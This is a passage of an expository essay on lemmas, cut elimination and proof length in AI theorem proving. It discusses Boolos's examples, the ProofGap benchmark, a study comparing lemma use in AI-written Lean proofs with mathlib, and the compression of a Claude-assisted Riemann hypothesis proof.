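*Don't eliminate cut* (Boolos, 1984) compares natural deduction with the tree method, a textbook technique for seeking a contradiction by breaking formulas into their parts. The tree method never introduces a lemma, so its proofs are cut-free. Boolos described inferences with short natural deduction proofs whose trees are exponentially larger. Both methods prove the same inferences, so the difference in length only matters to someone who has to write or search for the proof.

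Allowing lemmas doesn't always make a short proof possible. *A Curious Inference*, a separate paper by Boolos, gives an example. Its premises include a definition of a very fast-growing function f and the statement that if a number has property D, so does the next. The conclusion is that f(5,5) has D. According to *Explosion and Cut Required*, any proof of this in a standard first-order natural deduction system has more symbols than an exponential tower of 64 twos, even though such systems allow lemmas. In second-order logic, where a lemma can be about all properties at once, the proof is short enough for people to write down, and Jeff Ketland has formalized it in Isabelle/HOL. A solver may therefore need a richer language to state the lemma that makes a proof short.

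### Learning with and without lemmas

Lemmas could also reduce the number of example proofs a prover has to learn from. A theorem in statistical learning theory supports this for an idealized prover.

The prover faces a list of open goals and chooses a step, such as applying a rule. A proof checker then works out which goals remain, and the prover continues until none are left or it runs out of time. It learns by imitating a teacher's successful proofs. When it meets a new theorem, it tries only the k steps it considers most likely at each point. If the teacher's step is always among them, the search succeeds, so

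chance of failure ≤ L × (η + c·e^p).

L is the average number of decisions in a proof, and η is the chance that the teacher's choice falls outside its own k highest-ranked options. The imitation error e shrinks with training, while c and p are constants. The bound sums the chance of a miss at each decision, so it gets worse in proportion to L.

One learner trains on proofs that derive each lemma again every time it is used. Another represents each proof as a graph in which every shared lemma appears once, predicts such a graph for a new theorem, and reuses each lemma after proving it. If deriving B from A takes seven implications and the goal is (B∧B)∧(B∧B), the first learner has to derive B four times and join the results with three "and" steps, which makes 31 decisions. The second makes 10, seven to derive B and three to handle the blocks of the graph. If the goal has 20 layers of "and"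 instead of two, the first learner makes 8,388,607 decisions and the second makes 28.

If the imitation error falls like N^(−γ) with N training proofs, the number of proofs that guarantees a failure rate below δ grows like (L/δ)^(1/(pγ)). In the small example, the ratio between the two learners' numbers of training proofs is then about (31/10)^(1/(pγ)), or roughly 10 when pγ = 1/2. This ratio grows exponentially with the number of layers, which is the theorem's exponential separation.

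The result depends on several assumptions:

- The training proofs must reuse lemmas so heavily that writing them out makes the proofs exponentially longer.
- The learner without lemmas must treat each copy of a goal as a new problem. If it recognized the repetition and reused its earlier work, this disadvantage would disappear.
- The other learner must be able to predict a suitable graph from the statement of the theorem alone.
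- The teacher's steps must be predictable enough for a short list of candidates to contain them.

The third assumption is the most demanding because it requires the learner to be able to find the right lemmas. The second may not hold for language models, which can refer back to anything they have written.

The theorem also compares amounts of training data that are sufficient, not the minimum amounts needed. Proving that the first learner needs exponentially more data would require further assumptions, including that it rarely happens to find a different proof. The theorem is a reason to expect lemmas to help, but it involves no experiment on a model. How heavily real proofs reuse lemmas is a separate question, which people can answer by counting reuses in Lean proofs.

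### One gap or the whole exercise

The benchmark *ProofGap* comes closer to an experiment. It asks models to prove single steps ("gaps") of textbook solutions in Lean, given the premises and all the claims established earlier in the solution. Chaining the proofs of all the gaps with cuts would prove the whole exercise, so the benchmark in effect supplies the lemmas.

The researchers compared one gap from each of 280 exercises with the complete exercise. The table gives the percentage solved in one attempt and within eight. The "seven in a row" column is the first column raised to the seventh power, because the median exercise in the full benchmark has seven gaps.

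| Model | Gap, 1 attempt | Seven in a row | Exercise, 1 attempt | Gap, 8 attempts | Exercise, 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.3 | 20 | 13.0 | 87.9 | 21.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.5 | 17 | 8.2 | 87.9 | 13.9 |
| Kimi-K3 | 70.7 | 9 | 7.1 | 81.1 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52.5 | 1 | 2.9 | 67.5 | 5.0 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 29.7 | 0.02 | 4.0 | 39.3 | 7.1 |

GPT-5.6 Sol solved 87.9% of the gaps and 21.4% of the exercises within eight attempts. Most of this difference could come from the number of steps rather than the missing lemmas. If its errors were independent, GPT-5.6 Sol would get seven gaps in a row right only 20% of the time, even with every lemma supplied. It scored 13.0% on whole exercises. The 20% figure is a rough estimate, since the sample deliberately mixes shorter and longer exercises and its typical number of gaps may not be seven.

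Goedel-Prover, a small model trained specifically for Lean, solved far more exercises than the calculation predicts. One likely reason is that its successes cluster in easy exercises. It may also find proofs that differ from the textbook's. On the full benchmark, when it proved an exercise's complete theorem, it solved on average only 75% of that exercise's gaps, so some of the textbook's steps were probably avoidable.

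A model also gets fewer tokens to prove a whole exercise than to prove its gaps separately, because every attempt has the same limit of 8,192 tokens. Seven gaps attempted separately would get 57,344 tokens in total. A model that makes eight attempts at each gap can also succeed on different gaps in different attempts, whereas a proof of the whole exercise has to get everything right in a single attempt.

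GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 solved the same number of gaps within eight attempts, but GPT-5.6 Sol proved 60 of the 280 exercises and Claude proved 39. Whole proofs therefore depend on something that gap scores don't measure, which may be the ability to find intermediate claims or just the ability to write a proof short enough for the token limit.

The full benchmark gives a rough idea of how much supplying the lemmas would help Goedel-Prover. It solved at least one gap in 78% of the exercises it failed to prove, but at least three quarters of the gaps in only 5%. Combining its gap proofs could therefore complete at most 5% of the failed exercises. Goedel-Prover couldn't carry out most of the textbook's plan, so lacking a plan was not its only problem. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted only one gap per exercise, so the same calculation isn't possible for it.

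### The same theorem, posed three ways

A direct test would pose three versions of the same theorem. With four lemmas, the example from the start of this section has a depth of 13. Its proof takes 17 steps with lemmas and 76 as a tree.

| Version | What the model gets | What the checker accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Lemmas given | The premises, the goal and a list of the lemmas, each of which it must prove | Any valid proof |
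| Lemmas to be found | The premises and the goal | Any valid proof |
| Lemmas forbidden | The premises and the goal | Only proofs that use each derived line once |

The last two versions would also list true but useless claims, to match the length of the text. All versions should have the same output limit, high enough for the 76-step proof.

Comparing the last two versions would separate the effect of proof size from that of depth, which ProLoNg's shared texts couldn't do. Only the required number of steps changes between them; the premises, goal and depth stay the same. A model could still copy its earlier steps, so accuracy might hardly fall. That would suggest the number of *different* steps matters more than proof size. To check this, researchers could add a problem that needs 76 different steps at the same depth, although its text would be longer.

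The first two versions would measure how hard it is to find lemmas, but this example makes that too easy because every lemma is a single letter that already appears in the premises. The reachability problem is a better test because the model has to invent the lemma J, which is not stated in the problem. Proving that 64 is reachable takes 64 applications of the second premise, or six doublings with J. In the forbidden version, the checker would reject any intermediate claim that contains "for every".

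None of the experiments described so far includes all three versions. *ProofGap* could be used for part of the test because its exercises come with their intermediate claims written in Lean. Researchers could give a model a whole exercise with and without those claims, ask for one complete proof each time, and keep the token limit and number of attempts the same. If GPT-5.6 Sol's 21.4% rose sharply when it was given the claims, finding them would be a large part of its difficulty. If the figure barely changed, the difficulty would mostly be getting every step right within a single proof.

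## Do AI-written proofs use lemmas well?

A lemma shortens a proof only if the proof uses it more than once. In October 2026, Aryal counted those uses in about 26,000 proofs by an OpenAI model and 143,000 from mathlib, the main library of mathematics for the proof assistant Lean. Hundreds of people have contributed to mathlib, and its reviewers ask contributors to shorten and tidy a proof before accepting it. The AI-written proofs stated more lemmas than mathlib's, but those lemmas shortened the proofs less.

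### A lemma in Lean

Lean treats a proof as a program. A proof of p→q is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q, so modus ponens means applying that function to a proof of p. People and models usually write commands called tactics, which Lean uses to build the program, called the proof term. The kernel, a small part of Lean, then checks the proof term without using the tactics.

The proof that the thief fled can look like this:

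```
example (p q r s : Prop) (h1 : p) (h2 : p → q)
    (h3 : p → r) (h4 : q ∧ r → s) : s := by
  have h5 : q ∧ r := ⟨h2 h1, h3 h1⟩
  exact h4 h5
```

The first two lines name the premises h1 to h4 and state the goal, s. The `have` command proves the lemma q∧r and names it h5, and the last line uses h5. Proving a lemma and then using it this way is a cut. We eliminate the cut by replacing h5 with the lemma's proof, which leaves `h4 ⟨h2 h1, h3 h1⟩`.

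A cut is dead if the proof never uses the lemma, linear if it uses the lemma once, as in the cut above, and shared if it uses the lemma more than once. Eliminating a dead cut deletes the lemma's proof, and eliminating a linear cut moves that proof to where the lemma is used, so only shared cuts can make a proof smaller.

### Measuring what a lemma saves

Aryal measures a proof's size by the number of nodes in its proof term and compares three versions. One is the proof as written, and another is its cut-free form. The third is the best layout, which keeps the author's cuts that save space and eliminates the rest. Three formulas compare them:

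- Cut compression: κ = log₂(cut-free size / written size)
- Compressibility: χ = log₂(cut-free size / best size)
- Redundancy: ρ = log₂(written size / best size)

It follows that κ = χ − ρ. κ is measured in bits, and a κ of 1 means the lemmas halve the proof's size. A negative κ means the proof is larger with its lemmas than without them.

For a small example, let s be the lemma, and add the premises s→v ("if the thief fled, the owner called the police") and s→w ("if the thief fled, the insurer paid"). The goal is v∧w. If every statement in the tree counts as a node, the proof of s has 9 nodes. The rest of the proof has 5 (v∧w, v, w and the two new premises), each of the two uses of the lemma adds 1, and naming the lemma adds 1. The written proof therefore has 9 + 5 + 2 + 1 = 17 nodes, and the cut-free proof has 5 + 9 + 9 = 23.

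| Use of the lemma s | Written | Cut-free | Best | κ | χ | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice, to prove v∧w | 17 | 23 | 17 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Once, to prove v | 13 | 11 | 11 | −0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Never (v follows from x and x→v) | 13 | 3 | 3 | −2.12 | 0 | 2.12 |

A lemma that is used u times and has a proof of n nodes saves space when (u − 1) × n > u + 1. A lemma with a three-node proof therefore saves space only if it is used at least three times.

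### More lemmas, less saved

Aryal compiled 96 of the 524 projects in OpenAI's library and measured every proof with at least 10 steps. Because mathlib's editing could explain a difference, the study also includes two human research projects, on Carleson's theorem and on turning a sphere inside out. The study's two smaller AI-written collections are solutions to the 2025 Putnam competition and a proof about packing spheres. Mathematicians had drawn up a detailed plan for the eight-dimensional case of the sphere-packing proof before an AI called Gauss helped finish it, according to EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI*.

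| Collection | Proofs with a cut | Cuts that are shared | Proofs larger with their cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| mathlib | 17% | 25% | 13% |
| Human research | 33% | 22% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 47% | 16% | 40% |
| Sphere packing | 54% | 9% | 50% |
| Putnam | 73% | 10% | 67% |

The last column shows that 40% of OpenAI's proofs are larger with their cuts than without them, compared with 13% of mathlib's. Only proofs that contain cuts can count toward these percentages, and OpenAI's proofs contain cuts almost three times as often. Among proofs with cuts, the rates are closer, at about 85% for OpenAI and 76% for mathlib. Most of the difference therefore comes from how often the model states a lemma, and much less from whether its lemmas make the proofs smaller.

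The cuts also add little size. On average, they make an OpenAI proof about 2.5% larger and a mathlib proof about 1% smaller. Linear cuts can still be good writing, since 74% of mathlib's cuts are linear and presumably help the reader. They may also help an AI, because if a model states a claim before using it, Lean can report exactly which claim failed.

### The savings that authors miss

An author can also repeat an argument without making it a lemma. To measure this, Aryal eliminates every cut, looks for repeated subproofs, and names each one where doing so saves space. The total space saved is the available compression, and the realized share is the fraction of it that the author's own cuts achieve.

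| Collection | All proofs | Proofs that call no automation |
|---|---|---|
| mathlib | 73% | 86% |
| Human research | 61% | 82% |
| OpenAI | 31% | 55% |
| Sphere packing | 14% | 33% |

OpenAI's lemmas save slightly more than mathlib's in absolute terms, 0.035 bits per proof against 0.029. OpenAI's share is lower because its proofs contain about three times as much repetition that could be compressed (0.115 bits against 0.039).

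Much of that repetition comes from automation. A tactic such as `omega`, which solves whole-number arithmetic problems, writes a long certificate into the proof term to show that its answer is right. These certificates are repetitive, and an author can't name anything inside them. OpenAI's proofs call automation 21% of the time, compared with 4% for mathlib's, so the fairer comparison is 55% against 86%.

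Human authors miss savings in the same way. Mathlib includes a proof that the Cartan matrix of E₈, an 8-by-8 matrix, has determinant 1. The proof has 561,653 nodes in cut-free form, and its author's layout does not reduce that number. Naming the repeated parts would reduce it to 21,052.

These shares can make the problem look larger than it is. Based on Aryal's averages, removing useless lemmas and adding missed ones could shorten OpenAI's typical proof by about 10% and mathlib's by just under 2%. These savings are far smaller than the exponential ones that lemmas can achieve in theory.

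### Which differences survived the controls?

The next table gives the chance that a randomly chosen OpenAI project scores higher than a randomly chosen mathlib project, so 50% means no difference.

| Measure | All proofs | Proofs that call no automation |
|---|---|---|
| Lemmas per 100 steps | 94% | 95% |
| Redundancy (ρ) | 95% | 94% |
| Unused assumptions | 75% | 77% |
| Steps per theorem | 87% | 73% |
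| Compressibility (χ) | 63% | 55% |
| Realized share | 25% | 36% |

The surplus of lemmas doesn't depend on automation, but without automation the difference in compressibility is small enough to be due to chance. Aryal also attributes most of the extra length of OpenAI's proofs to automation, though they are still longer 73% of the time without it.

Longer proofs might simply be harder to lay out well, so Aryal grouped the proofs by cut-free size. The mathlib proofs realized a larger share in every size group from 30 nodes up.

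Mathlib's editing is a more serious worry, because AI-written proofs rarely go through it, so the comparison is between polished text and drafts. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that none of the 13 million lines of Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem can currently enter mathlib, whose reviewers are reluctant to take on AI-generated code. The human research projects are a better comparison. They leave assumptions and lemmas unused about as often as OpenAI's project does, but the OpenAI project has higher redundancy 85% of the time. On proofs without automation, the human projects achieve nearly as much of the available compression as mathlib does. So the difference in editing explains some of the untidiness in OpenAI's proofs, but apparently not the surplus of lemmas.

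Aryal also compared the mix of steps in each library, ignoring names and the details of each statement. OpenAI's mix was 5.8 times as far from mathlib's as random samples of mathlib were from the rest. The ratio was still 4.6 among proofs already in their best layout, so useless lemmas, which add steps of their own, can't explain the whole gap. The ratio fell to between 3.4 and 3.9 when Aryal collapsed or removed the output of automation. This comparison doesn't control for subject, so part of the remaining gap may come from OpenAI's projects covering different mathematics.

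A Lean project also states lemmas as separate theorems, outside any single proof, and these reduce its size far more than `have` does. Inlining them all would make the median mathlib project about 2.1 times as large and the median OpenAI project about 2.8 times as large. OpenAI seemed to gain more from such lemmas than mathlib in an early sample of 67 projects, but with 94 projects the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.11). The evidence that AI-written proofs use lemmas poorly is therefore limited to lemmas inside a proof.

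### A theorem that caught the code's mistakes

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote all the code for the study at Aryal's direction. An error in that code could easily have been mistaken for a finding, so Aryal tested the measurements against theorems they must satisfy.

According to one of these theorems, eliminating a cut can create a new one only if the lemma contains an implication. For example, suppose the lemma is p→s, and the proof later applies it to p. Replacing the lemma's name with its proof puts a function directly next to its input, which is a new cut.

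In the first measurements, more than half of the mathlib proofs where new cuts appeared seemed to violate this rule. The rule is a theorem, so the measurements had to be wrong. Aryal printed a counterexample and found two errors in the code. The first was that it didn't count implications hidden inside definitions. For example, "A is a subset of B" means "if x is in A, then x is in B", but the code didn't treat it as an implication. The second was that it missed some cuts. After these fixes the rule held for 99.6% of the 1,100 relevant mathlib proofs, and after a few more fixes it held for every proof in every collection.

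This is a good way to find errors, but it tests only part of the code. For instance, the rule could still hold despite a mistake in counting repeated subproofs. Two separate computations of cut-free size give some reassurance about such mistakes, because they agreed for 98.5% of mathlib's proofs, and new cuts explain the exceptions.

### What the study can't measure

One author ran the study on one laptop, and mathlib is the study's only large reference. The human research code comes from only two efforts.

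The count of repeated subproofs includes only identical ones. If a proof makes the same argument about the number 3 and then the number 5, a mathematician would probably replace both with one general lemma, but Aryal's program treats them as unrelated. Finding general lemmas is arguably a more important skill than spotting identical subproofs, and language models could be better or worse at it than these figures suggest.

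Other work suggests that AI-written proofs can be shortened by much more than 10%. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2026) trained a model to simplify Lean proofs and reduced their length by up to 87% on one set of competition problems and 57% on another. Their model can replace an argument with a different one, whereas Aryal's best layout keeps the argument and only changes which parts have names.

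### From 17 million lines to 76,000

The largest example of such shortening came a month after Aryal's study. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. He had found it with Anthropic's model Claude. Lean users checked the proof within a day, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

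*The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the proof's code, counts 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports around 819,000 theorems and lemmas.

Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a rewritten version, again produced with Claude. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the new version proves the same five theorems and comes in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000. Rubinstein ran the compact edition through Lean's kernel and five independent checkers, and all accepted it.

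The figure of 76,000 leaves out comments and blank lines. Including those, the compact edition has about 113,000 lines, so the proof became roughly 150 times shorter. The readable edition has about four times as much code as the compact one, which shows how much a line count depends on style.

Unused lemmas were not the main reason the original was so long. According to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, volunteers had already tried deleting everything the final theorems didn't depend on. This would have removed at most about 8% of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled.

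Most of the original builds mathematical tools that mathlib lacked, and the final argument makes up only 6.6% of it. If that share applies to lines, the final argument had over a million lines, about ten times as many as the whole compact edition, so Sernau's team must have shortened both the tools and the argument.

Sernau has said little about the method, but Jay quotes an outline of it. Sernau expanded the definitions to get one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications there, and then packed the result up again. This allowed simplifications across files. Some parts needed completely new arguments, one of which removed everything related to Vandiver's conjecture.

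Unrolling and repacking resembles Aryal's procedure, which eliminates every cut and then names the repeated parts. If the Riemann proof were like OpenAI's, choosing better lemmas inside each proof would save about 10%, but Sernau's team removed over 99% of the lines. The savings must have come mostly from changes that Aryal's measures don't cover, such as merging material across files and replacing arguments. No one appears to have published a breakdown of the savings or applied Aryal's measures to either version of the proof.

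Claude wrote all the code of the short version under human direction, so the length of the first version doesn't show that the AI couldn't write a shorter one. Aryal's figures are likewise best read as describing what a model writes when its task is to get a proof accepted, and useless lemmas don't stop Lean from accepting a proof.

### Working with a checker and answering alone

Leading models failed on ProLoNg's proofs of a few thousand steps, but they had to answer in one go, without tools. An agent writing Lean can submit a step, read the error message and try again, which may help explain how a proof could reach 819,000 lemmas.

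Suppose a model gets each step right with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The table compares three ways of working.

| Steps | One attempt, no checker | Eight attempts, checked at the end | Checked after every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 99.9% | About 51 tries |
| 200 | 13% | 68% | About 202 tries |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.03% | About 1,010 tries |

The middle columns give the chance of a correct proof, and the last gives the average number of tries needed to complete a proof. With a check after every step, the model always finishes eventually, and the average number of tries grows in proportion to the proof's length. Even a model that got half its steps wrong would need about 400 tries on average to complete a 200-step proof.

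Real agents don't meet these assumptions. A model can repeat the same error on every try, and a checker can't fix a plan built on the wrong lemmas. Still, the calculation shows how an agent could write an enormous correct proof despite an error rate that would ruin a long answer written without a checker.

Lemmas also help because an agent can use a lemma's statement without rereading its proof once Lean has accepted it. The files of the original Riemann proof average about 99 lines, and the longest chain of files that build on one another is 203 files long. An agent could therefore work on a small part at a time, whereas a model answering a ProLoNg question has to find what it needs in a text of up to 62,000 tokens.

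These proofs show that a proof's size doesn't stop current models when they have a checker and enough time. They also show that models can help find lemmas that work for a very hard theorem, though Alpöge guided the early approach. The published files contain only what Lean accepted, so they don't show how many tries a lemma took, how often a step failed the first time, or whether failures became more common with depth or with certain rules.
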